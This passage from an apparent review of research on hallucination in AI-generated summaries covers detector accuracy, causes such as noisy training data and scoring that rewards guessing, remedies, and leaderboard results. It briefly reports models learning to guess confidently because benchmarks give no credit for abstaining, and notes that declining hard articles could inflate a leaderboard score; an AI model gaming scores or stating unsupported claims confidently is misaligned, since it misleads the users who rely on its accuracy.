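Bao and colleagues then tested 12 detectors, counting both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, and the open version of HHEM scored 51%.

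These figures don't show how well detectors work on ordinary summaries, because the test used summaries on which five detectors disagreed. At least one detector must be wrong about each such summary, so this selection guarantees poor results for at least some of the five. The scores also depend on how doubtful labels are treated. When Tamber and colleagues left out the summaries labelled benign or questionable, GPT-4o scored 63% with a similar instruction, compared with 56% in the original test. The best judge in their test, OpenAI's o3-mini, still reached only 69%.

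### Showing the judge labelled examples

To do better, Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article that people have already checked. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries. To assess one of them, FaithJudge includes the other nine in the prompt, along with the annotators' marks, labels and references to the article.

With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 84%. Its verdicts on 750 summaries were:

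| Annotators' label | Judge: consistent | Judge: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |

The 84% comes from the top and bottom rows. The judge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87%). More examples mainly helped it catch more hallucinations. A majority vote among several models did not beat o3-mini alone.

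Tamber and colleagues also ranked the ten language models by how often they hallucinated. The ranking based on FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 pairs of models in a different order from the annotators' ranking. Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM, did so for 16 pairs, and a random ranking would do so for about 22. Part of the leaderboard's difference may come from its larger set of articles.

FaithJudge works only on articles for which people have already labelled other summaries. It can test each new language model on this fixed set, but checking a summary of a new article still requires a classifier or a judge that works without labelled examples.

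Judges still made many mistakes on individual sentences in 2026. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several of them with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The least accurate, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed on up to 29%. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If a judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about each sentence, and the mistakes are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 41% of five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁵). Only one person annotated the sentences, so some of the disagreements may have been that person's mistakes.

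Both o3-mini and Qwen3-32B are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. Researchers may also be able to get more information from existing judges. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) presents evidence that a judge's internal activity can contain information about a summary's quality that the judge's score leaves out. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also studies the internal mechanisms behind such scores.

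### Why most alarms can be false

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to good and bad summaries, however rare the bad ones are. But when bad summaries are rarer, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false, which matters to anyone who has to act on them.

Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a hallucination, and that a detector is right 75% of the time on both good and bad ones. Out of 10,000 summaries:

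- 500 are bad. The detector flags 375 of them and misses 125.
- 9,500 are good. The detector passes 7,125 of them and wrongly flags 2,375.

It raises 2,750 alarms, and only 375 of them, or about 14%, are correct. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of summaries that are bad (the base rate), s is the share of bad summaries that the detector flags, and f is the share of good summaries that it flags by mistake. The next table applies the formula to this detector and to one with FaithJudge's rates. The second and third base rates come from the early counts by Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues and by Maynez and colleagues:

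| Share of summaries that are bad | Alarms correct, 75% detector | Alarms correct, FaithJudge's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 30% | 56% | 72% |
| 73% | 89% | 94% |

The same detector becomes less useful as summarisers improve, because it has more good summaries to flag by mistake. The last column is only a rough guide, because FaithJudge's rates come from hard cases, and it may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary summaries.

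Even the 75% detector helps. An editor who checked its 2,750 alarms would find 375 errors, while one who checked 2,750 summaries at random would find about 138. Only 1.7% of the summaries the detector passed would be bad, down from 5% overall. But the editor would still have to check more than a quarter of the summaries, and most of the alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to pass about 96% of good summaries while still catching 75% of the bad ones.

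The same arithmetic affects attempts to measure hallucination rates with a detector. This one would flag 27.5% of the summaries, more than five times the true rate. Researchers who know the detector's own error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.275 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05

The correction works only if s and f are the same for every summariser, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest they often differ. Without the correction, a leaderboard would also make models look more alike than they are. A model that hallucinated in 10% of its summaries instead of 5% would have 30% of them flagged instead of 27.5%.

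## Why summarisers invent, and what has reduced it

A checker catches errors only after a summariser has made them, so preventing them requires knowing what causes them. Early explanations centred on the training examples. Later ones added the goal of training, the knowledge a model picks up from other documents, and the tests developers use to compare models. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) note in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that poor training data may also interact with an unstable way of choosing words, so fixing one cause can leave many errors behind.

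### Reference summaries that go beyond the article

About three quarters of the reference summaries in the BBC collection contain details the rest of the article does not support, and a network trained on them learns to add such details too.

To test how much this matters, Cao, Dong and Cheung divided the BBC training examples into about 50,000 clean ones and about 150,000 noisy ones, in which the reference summary includes a name, date or similar item that the article lacks. They then trained networks on sets of equal size with different shares of noisy examples. With more noise, the summaries contained fewer true items but scored higher on ROUGE.

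ROUGE rose because some of the additions matched ones the journalists had made, so a developer who chose training data by ROUGE would have kept the noisy examples. Cao, Dong and Cheung used their program to sort the items added by the network trained only on noisy examples into true and false. Of the items classed as true, 50.5% also appeared in the reference summary, compared with 12.7% of those classed as false.

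The simplest remedy is to delete the noisy training examples. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) tested this on articles whose reference summaries added no names or numbers. The F1 score for names and numbers rose from 63.0 to 66.0, with little loss on ROUGE. However, such a filter removes about three quarters of the BBC examples and around 30% of those from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

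*CaPE* (2021) points out that the deleted examples also contain useful lessons about the task, and that the remaining summaries are less varied. Its method instead trains a network on all the examples, then trains one copy further on the cleanest examples and another on the worst. It then shifts the original network towards the first copy and away from the second. This keeps all the data but adds two rounds of training.

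Deleting training examples is least attractive where good ones are scarce, as in summaries of hospital stays. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), researchers rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. A program generated several revisions of each sentence, and the best-scoring one replaced the original. The filters they tried for comparison did so poorly that they dropped plans for another filter. Some of the program's revisions may also be wrong.

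In 2020, Daniel Kang and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which filters training examples without needing a list of bad ones. After some ordinary training, it skips the examples whose reference summaries the network gives the lowest probability, on the theory that an unsupported summary is hard to predict from its article. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reported that this reduced invented names in BBC summaries, but a considerable share of the summaries still contained them. A whole summary's probability was a poor guide to its accuracy, presumably because an accurate summary with unusual wording is also hard to predict. The probabilities of individual names separated true from false more clearly.

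### A goal that rewards likely words

Clean examples would not remove the problem, because the usual training goal does not mention truth. Training raises the log-likelihood of the reference summary:

log P(summary | source) = log P(w₁ | source) + log P(w₂ | source, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | source, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A summary's log-probability is the logarithm of the product of its words' probabilities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each word adds its own amount to the total, and a total closer to zero is better. The total gives no extra weight to the word that determines whether a sentence is true.

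Many summarisers use the same sum to choose their output. Suppose one has written "Harwick council voted to close the pool" and is comparing two endings. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Ending | First word | Second word | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amid protests" | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.71 |
| "over costs" | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2.81 |

The Harwick article gives the cost of the roof as the reason for the closure and does not mention protests. But many other reports of closures do, and "protests" often follows "amid", so the false ending gets the better score.

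Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, added entailment to the choice of words. Their program, like many summarisers, keeps several partial summaries at once and considers likely next words for each. It then does the following:

1. It completes every candidate by repeatedly taking the most likely next word, because entailment programs work on whole sentences.
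2. An entailment program estimates the probability that the article entails the completed draft.
3. The program mixes this with the ordinary probability of the next word: score = (1 − α) × P(next word) + α × P(article entails draft).
4. It adds the result to the partial summary's running total and keeps the partial summaries with the highest totals.

A higher α gives more weight to entailment. In one example, a man died after a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams. All five candidate summaries reported that Williams herself had died when α was 0, but none did when α was 0.2.

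Four people rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rose slightly, from 3.37 to 3.48, but the sample was small. The automatic scores disagreed with one another on BBC articles and fell on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Sridhar and Visser suggest that the ordinary method scored better on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles because it copied slightly more. The program also needs a lot of computation, because with five partial summaries it has to complete and check at least ten drafts for nearly every word.

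### Penalising words that suit the topic

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), Chae, Choi and colleagues tried to lower the score of words like "protests" directly. They argue that a text's topic leads the model to write what is usual for that topic. In their main example, the source reported that many Scottish businesses would have a successful 2017. An earlier method's summary had the Scottish Chambers of Commerce "issue a warning" about the economy, probably because warnings are common in economic news.

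Their method picks three keywords from the article to represent its topic, such as "economy", "businesses" and "GDP". It then scores each possible next word w:

score(w) = log P(w | source, keywords, earlier words) − λ × u × log P(w | keywords, earlier words)

The first probability comes from the summariser, and the second from a smaller language model that is given only the keywords and the summary so far. λ sets the size of the penalty. The switch u is 1 when the summariser spreads its probability over many words, which is when it tends to hallucinate, and 0 otherwise. An earlier version of the method left out the keywords, so it penalised words that are common in general rather than words that are common for the topic.

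Suppose the summariser gives "warned" a probability of 0.30 and "said" 0.20, while the smaller model gives them 0.25 and 0.05. (These numbers are invented too.) If u is 1 and λ is 0.5:

- "warned": log 0.30 − 0.5 × log 0.25 = −1.20 + 0.69 = −0.51
- "said": log 0.20 − 0.5 × log 0.05 = −1.61 + 1.50 = −0.11

"Said" now wins, because the article raised its probability much more than it raised that of "warned".

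On 11,333 BBC articles, the method raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, from 60.0 to 60.8 out of 100, while ROUGE-L fell from 35.9 to 35.8. The improvement is too consistent to be chance, but few readers would notice it. Chae and colleagues also examined 500 summaries and still found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords had not captured the article's topic. The summariser does not need retraining, but the second model has to run alongside it.

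### Knowledge from other documents

A model can also add a specific fact that it learned in training. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes how the pretrained network PEGASUS summarised an article about why it was too dangerous to evacuate a group of Americans. The summary got the main point right but included Ivan Watson, whom the article does not mention. Watson is a senior CNN correspondent, and the researchers think the network most likely took his name from several training articles that linked him with Yemen.

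This cause is hard to prove in any single case, because one cannot tell from the output whether a name came from a remembered article or from a guess that happened to fit. It is also hard to remove, because the same stored knowledge let BART correctly expand "Mr Juncker" to "Jean-Claude Juncker", and a model could not write at all without knowledge from other texts. The realistic aim is to make the model rely on the source when it summarises.

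One way is preference training, which uses pairs of summaries, one good and one bad. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of good summaries. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used a method called direct preference optimisation, which widens the gap between the two. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(good) ÷ P_old(good)) − log(P_new(bad) ÷ P_old(bad))])

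P_old is a summary's probability before the preference training, and P_new is its probability now. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and Lakara and colleagues set it to 0.5.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the bad one, the part in square brackets becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ gives 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41.

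Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase made the bad summaries for preference training by damaging good ones. A language model replaced names and similar items with false ones, then reworded some sentences and added unsupported material. The style had to stay the same, or the model being trained might learn to prefer a style instead of accuracy. The smallest model scored 0.77 for faithfulness when trained on pairs with false names and a little invented material. It scored 0.71 with false names alone or with heavy invention, slightly lower than with no preference training.

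The next table gives the share of statements that an LLM judge, GPT-4o, found faithful in summaries by four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Preference training clearly helped the smallest model, but at 3 billion parameters and above it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Using a larger model helped far more. The method is therefore mainly of interest to organisations that have to run a small model on their own computers, for instance because they can't send documents elsewhere. They also need good reference summaries, which are deliberately damaged to make the worse examples for training. The test measured all kinds of errors together, so it doesn't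 show that the training made models less likely to override the source with stored knowledge.

### Tests that reward a guess

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered a more general, two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. They proved that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in that text is true.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

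error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays, the fraction in the formula is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, so its error rate when classifying is close to one half and its error rate when writing such dates is close to 1. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

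Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not remove these errors. They examined ten popular tests of language models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Because developers want high scores, they end up with models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions and scoring a correct answer 1 point, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −t ÷ (1 − t). If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so leaving the question blank would score better. The paper does not include a model trained with this scoring, so its effect on hallucination is unknown. The main difficulty would be persuading the people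 who run the popular tests to change them.

The argument about birthdays applies only partly to summaries. A summariser doesn't have to remember when the Mill Lane pool opened, because the article gives the year. The proof does cover details the summariser adds from memory, such as a first name or a title. Kalai and colleagues also discuss mistakes that models make with all the information in front of them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, since a related model that reasons step by step counted correctly. When a summary confuses who said what, the mistake looks more like this miscount than a forgotten birthday.

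Scoring summaries with ROUGE can also reward guessing. Leaving out a doubtful detail or hedging it is like leaving an answer blank, and ROUGE gives no credit for doing so. A guessed name raises the score if it matches the reference summary and lowers precision only a little if it is wrong. However, tests made specifically for faithfulness penalise every unsupported claim and reward caution. The ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mostly cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. A model that learns to guess on those tests might also guess in its summaries, but they did not test this.

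Human preferences may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Programs trained to imitate their ratings learn the same bias, and using language models as judges makes the bias worse. This would help to explain why summaries so often drop a "may" or a "might".

A summariser can in principle avoid hallucination, since a program that always returns the article's first sentence never adds anything to the article. It is harder to stay faithful while also condensing and rewording. Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable, which is too pessimistic in principle for summaries. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and infers that the practical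 goal is to manage and disclose errors.

### Checking and rewriting the draft

The remedies described so far try to produce a better first draft. Another approach is to correct the draft afterwards. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, used the same language model as critic and editor. The critic rates a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 5, the editor identifies words that the article does not support and rewrites the summary. In some versions, the editor also names the type of error, using FRANK's classes. The new summary goes back to the critic, for up to five rounds.

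They tested this on the FRANK summaries. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score from QAFactEval, the question-answering checker, rose from 2.43 to 3.64. Scores from two other automatic checkers barely changed, one rising from 0.80 to just above 0.80 and the other from 0.37 to 0.39. The model changed 98.6% of the unfaithful summaries, but that figure includes changes that did not fix the error.

QAFactEval's scores also call for some caution. In a second collection, people had corrected the summaries by hand, and QAFactEval gave their versions 2.55 and the model's 2.67. One of the other checkers scored the human corrections higher. The model may have edited better than people, but it seems at least as likely that QAFactEval's scores depend on something besides accuracy.

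Asking the model to point out the error before rewriting generally helped, even when it pointed to the wrong place. The words it picked often differed from those human annotators had marked, yet the resulting edits scored about as well as edits based on the human marks. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the error matters more than locating it exactly. The method requires up to five rounds of editing and checking for each summary. The summaries came from older systems, so the test does not show how well a language model corrects the subtler errors of another language model.

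Piya and Beheshti (2026) built a longer version of this loop for medical notes in *AgenticSum*:

1. The program ranks the sentences of the note by how much attention a model gives to the words in them, and keeps a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones.
2. A language model writes a draft from these sentences.
3. The program flags doubtful sentences in the draft, using two tests. One asks a model whether the note explicitly supports the sentence. The other measures how much of the model's attention went to the source, and how much to its own earlier words, while it was writing the sentence.
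4. The model rewrites the flagged sentences and leaves the rest alone.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no new sentence is flagged, the attention scores settle, or the program reaches a limit on rounds.

An LLM judge rated hallucination in the summaries from 1 (none) to 5 (major). On hospital notes, the average was 2.11 for a plain language model and 1.88 for AgenticSum. On conversations between patients and doctors, the averages were 2.20 and 2.08. The difference was much larger when 23 volunteers rated summaries of three notes on a similar scale, with averages falling from between 3.7 and 4.1 to about 2. But Piya and Beheshti used drafts known to contain hallucinations, which left more room for improvement than a typical draft would. Only a minority of the volunteers had medical degrees.

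The loop checks only what the draft contains, so it can miss facts the draft left out. In one of Piya and Beheshti's examples, a draft about a man with severe depression gave him a history of car accidents and a "Dr. Stern", neither of which was in the note. The program removed both, but the corrected version still left out the suicidal thoughts that the note said he had had the night before. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that some omissions remain. The repeated passes also take more computing than a single draft.

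Williams tried giving models more material before they wrote. For each of 200 clinical trials, a search program found ten related research abstracts and put them in the prompt ahead of the trial record, with instructions to use them only as background. Across 1,800 summaries by three models, the share of sentences that passed an entailment test rose by 1.3 percentage points.

The improvement was statistically significant but very small, and it may not reflect a drop in unsupported claims, the most common fault. In a sample of 51 summaries that Williams scored by hand, the entailment score had no meaningful correlation with such claims. The method adds up to 15,000 characters to each prompt. It also supplies new facts that a model could wrongly attribute to the trial, although the instructions forbid this.

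### Faithfulness through copying

Any of these gains could come from more copying, which makes a system more faithful. Durmus and colleagues observed in 2020 that errors grew more frequent as systems reworded more. In an extreme case from Chae and colleagues, a sentence picked at random from the article scored 97.6 on AlignScore, compared with 60.8 for their own system, but it was a poor summary, with a ROUGE-L of only 11.1.

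Summarisers can also score higher on faithfulness by saying less. Chae and colleagues also tested FactPEG, a summariser whose training rewarded faithfulness. It scored higher than their method on AlignScore, but its whole summary of an article about a fall in Bitcoin's price was "The crypto-currency, Bitcoin." Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to be more faithful, so they also reported the average of faithfulness and completeness.

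Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found a way to distinguish real improvement in faithfulness from mere copying. They divided the Gigaword headlines into four groups by the share of words that also appeared in the source sentence, and trained a separate BART model on each group. None of the four models had a special mechanism for faithfulness, so comparing them shows how much faithfulness a given amount of copying brings. Three online workers then judged each system's headlines for 200 source sentences.

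Ladhak and colleagues compared these copies with BART trained on all the data, with loss truncation, and with token masking, which trains only on the words that a checker considers supported. In the table, the last column is a straight-line estimate from the two nearest copies:

| System | Words from the source | "Faithful" votes | Expected for that much copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the most reworded group | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
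| Copy trained on the second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Copy trained on the third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Copy trained on the least reworded group | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Token masking | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation and token masking both produced more faithful summaries than ordinary BART, but not more faithful than expected from how much they copied from the source. On a second collection, made up of how-to articles, token masking did slightly better than expected, while loss truncation again did not.

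Ladhak and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that most of the improvement came from copying. Summaries from the model trained with loss truncation used only 3.4 points more of the source's words than those from ordinary BART. By the same estimate, this would account for less than one point of faithfulness, but the gain was nearly four. The table does show that loss truncation had no advantage over a simple choice of training examples, since the model trained on the third group did about as well while copying less. With 200 headlines, each score has a margin of error of up to about five points, so some of these gaps may be chance.

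The selector in the last row is their own remedy. For each source sentence, it takes the four copies' headlines, checks them with a version of FactCC that they had retrained on the workers' judgements, and chooses the passing headline that rewords the source most. It was slightly more faithful than ordinary BART and copied much less, but it requires four trained summarisers and about 2,400 human judgements.

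A better checker could improve on it considerably. When Ladhak and colleagues used the workers' judgements to choose among the four headlines, 98% of the votes were "faithful", and only 63.6% of the words came from the source. For nearly every sentence, one of the four copies had already produced a faithful headline, so the remaining problem was to identify it.

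## Large language models as summarisers, 2022 to 2026

Until about 2021, most neural summarisers learned the task from a collection of articles with reference summaries. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of general text, so it can summarise on request without such a collection. By 2023 some researchers thought that these models had almost solved the problem of hallucination, but the errors reappeared when the models summarised longer and more specialised documents.

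### Readers prefer the prompted summaries

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with models trained on large collections of news summaries. GPT-3 received only a description of the task. Across about 1,000 judgements, people overwhelmingly preferred its summaries, which also avoided faults typical of the collections, such as poor factuality. A likely reason is that GPT-3 had not been tuned to imitate reference summaries containing unsupported details, such as those from the BBC.

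Goyal and colleagues also found that automatic scores, with or without a reference summary, could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. Researchers who relied on those scores could have missed the change.

For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak and colleagues hired freelance writers to produce better reference summaries. People rated the best models' summaries about as highly as the writers'. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), Pu, Gao and Wan tested five kinds of summarising. People preferred the language models' summaries to those by humans and by specially trained systems, and the models' summaries contained fewer extrinsic hallucinations. Pu, Gao and Wan concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary.

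These studies tested models that are now several generations old, and they had limits even at the time. Their preference tests did not check summaries against the source. *DecipherPref* (2023), an analysis of what drives such preferences, reports that people tend to favour longer news summaries, which can give more detail. Longer summaries also have more room for errors, so people may prefer the summary that is more likely to contain them. Reference summaries as flawed as the BBC ones were also a low standard to beat.

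### Rates below 2% on short passages

Vectara's leaderboard, which began in 2023, seemed to confirm that hallucination was becoming rare. The company gave each model 1,000 short documents, asked for a concise summary based only on the passage, and used its own detector, HHEM, to flag hallucinations. Some models refused some documents, so Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 that every model had summarised.

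In August 2025 the rates on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ran from 0.6% to 29.9%, and 25 models were below 2%. The next table follows three developers from older models to newer ones:

| Developer | Hallucination rates, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9%, GPT-4 1.8%, GPT-4o 1.5%, GPT-5 at high effort 1.4% |
| Google | PaLM 2 14.1%, Gemini Pro 7.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) 6.6%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.7% |
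| Anthropic | Claude 2 17.4%, Claude 3 Opus 10.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 4.2% |

Google's and Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this test. OpenAI's models had little room to improve because their hallucination rates were low from the start. The ranking meant very little at the top of the table, since the detector flagged about 5 summaries by the top-ranked model and about 16 by the 25th.

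The passages were also very short. Tamber and colleagues put the median at about 217 words, and a quarter of the passages had 42 words or fewer, shorter than the 58-word news item about the Harwick pool. Most models' summaries averaged between 60 and 110 words, so the models had little to leave out or confuse.

The true rates were probably higher than the published ones. If a detector flags only 1.4% of a model's summaries, it can't be wrongly flagging many good ones, so most of its mistakes must be missed hallucinations. The open version of HHEM had an average balanced accuracy of 66% on other collections. A detector with that accuracy and no false alarms would catch only 32% of hallucinations, and GPT-5's 1.4% would then imply a true rate of about 4.4%. This estimate is rough because the leaderboard used a commercial version of HHEM and those collections may have been harder.

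Vectara also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its own language model, Mockingbird 2 Echo, came fifth in the August 2025 table with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. The company chose the articles, built the detector and competed in the ranking, though nothing suggests that it skewed the results.

### A harder test in late 2025

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test because so many models had similar scores at the top of the leaderboard that it could no longer separate them. The new test uses more than 7,700 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half are what Vectara calls low-complexity texts, such as a first-person account of panic attacks. The other half are harder, such as a manual that explains which pins on a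 device control how it starts up, where a summary could swap two groups of pins and still read well.

The instructions also became stricter. They tell the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and limit the summary to 20% of the original's length. A model may reply that it can't summarise the text. Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate and reports them separately, because a model could otherwise improve its score by declining difficult articles.

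Rates rose for most of the leading models:

| Model | Original test, August 2025 | Harder test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

With 7,700 articles, chance could shift a rate like Gemini 3 Pro's by less than one percentage point. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, hallucinated slightly more than gpt-oss-120b on the short passages but had the lowest rate of all on the harder test. Results on the short passages were therefore a poor guide to how models would handle long or technical ones.

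The table can't show which change mattered most. The articles and the instructions both changed, and so did the detector, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co. Some of the rise could come from a detector that catches more hallucinations or raises more false alarms on long texts. Within the new test, where the instructions and the detector are the same for every article, Vectara found that rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length.

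### Why rates rise with length

A hallucination rate counts summaries that contain at least one error, so it rises with the number of sentences even if each sentence is as reliable as before. Suppose that each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination. The probability that one sentence is sound is 1 − p. If errors occur independently, the probability that all n sentences are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so:

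P(at least one hallucination) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per sentence, a ten-sentence summary has a 9.6% chance of containing a hallucination. The table gives the results for other lengths and error rates:

| Error rate per sentence | 3 sentences | 10 sentences | 30 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
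| 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 45.5% | 86.7% |

This effect alone could account for a large rise. At high effort, GPT-5's summaries in the original test averaged 96 words, or about four sentences. A hallucination rate of 1.4% per summary therefore means about 0.35% per sentence. At the same rate per sentence, a 30-sentence summary would have a 10% chance of containing a hallucination. With sentences of the same length, that summary would be about 720 words long, which the new instructions allow for any article of 3,600 words or more.

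Flash-Lite's rise might then be small only because its summaries were short. A fair comparison would measure errors per sentence or claim, as well as counting the summaries that contain any errors.

The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it treats errors as independent, although they often cluster, for instance when a summariser mistakes one person for another and repeats the mistake in the next three sentences. Clustering leaves more summaries free of errors than the formula predicts. Second, it treats p as constant, although it probably varies. Each sentence may be less reliable when the document is long, because there are more names and figures to mix up and related facts may be many pages apart. A detector's false alarms can also build up over a long summary, which would inflate the measured rate.

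### Summaries of whole books

People find it hard to check a summary of a book they haven't read. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues therefore hired people who had already read the novels being summarised. The books had come out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised 26 books, and the readers judged 3,158 claims from the summaries.

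Claude 3 Opus did best, with over 90% of its claims faithful. The book summaries averaged about 24 claims each. If 10% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 92% of summaries of that length will contain at least one error.

Most of the errors concerned events or a character's state, such as what they knew or felt. A reader usually had to reason from several parts of the story to refute one. The language models that Kim, Chang and colleagues tried as judges were poor at finding these errors. The summaries also gave too much weight to the ends of the books.

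Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and newer models would very likely do better. The study's design remains useful because it measures errors per claim and relies on people who know the source well.

### Whether reasoning makes summaries worse

Several of the models that exceeded 10% on Vectara's harder test, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Vectara highlighted this result but did not explain it. The result is surprising because reasoning helps models with mathematics and programming, so one might expect it to help them check a summary too.

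The older table allows a closer look, because it lists some models both with and without reasoning, or with different amounts of it:

| Less reasoning | Rate | More reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | The same, with thinking | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 1.3% | The same, with thinking | 1.8% |
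| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% |

On short passages, more reasoning clearly helped GPT-5 and made almost no difference to Claude. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model did much worse, and its hallucination rate fell to 7.7% in a version released in May 2025. The differences for o4-mini and Gemini are small enough to be chance. Reasoning itself does not seem to cause hallucination, but how a developer trains a model to reason may.

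Longer summaries may partly explain why some reasoning models hallucinate more. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote summaries of about 200 words and hallucinated in 16.1% of them. Qwen2.5-32B, a related model without reasoning, averaged 68 words per summary and hallucinated in 3.0%. If every 68 words carried the same independent risk of hallucination, tripling the length would raise 3.0% to about 8.7%, so length could account for nearly half of the gap. Length can't explain DeepSeek R1's higher rate than V3's, because R1's summaries were slightly shorter.

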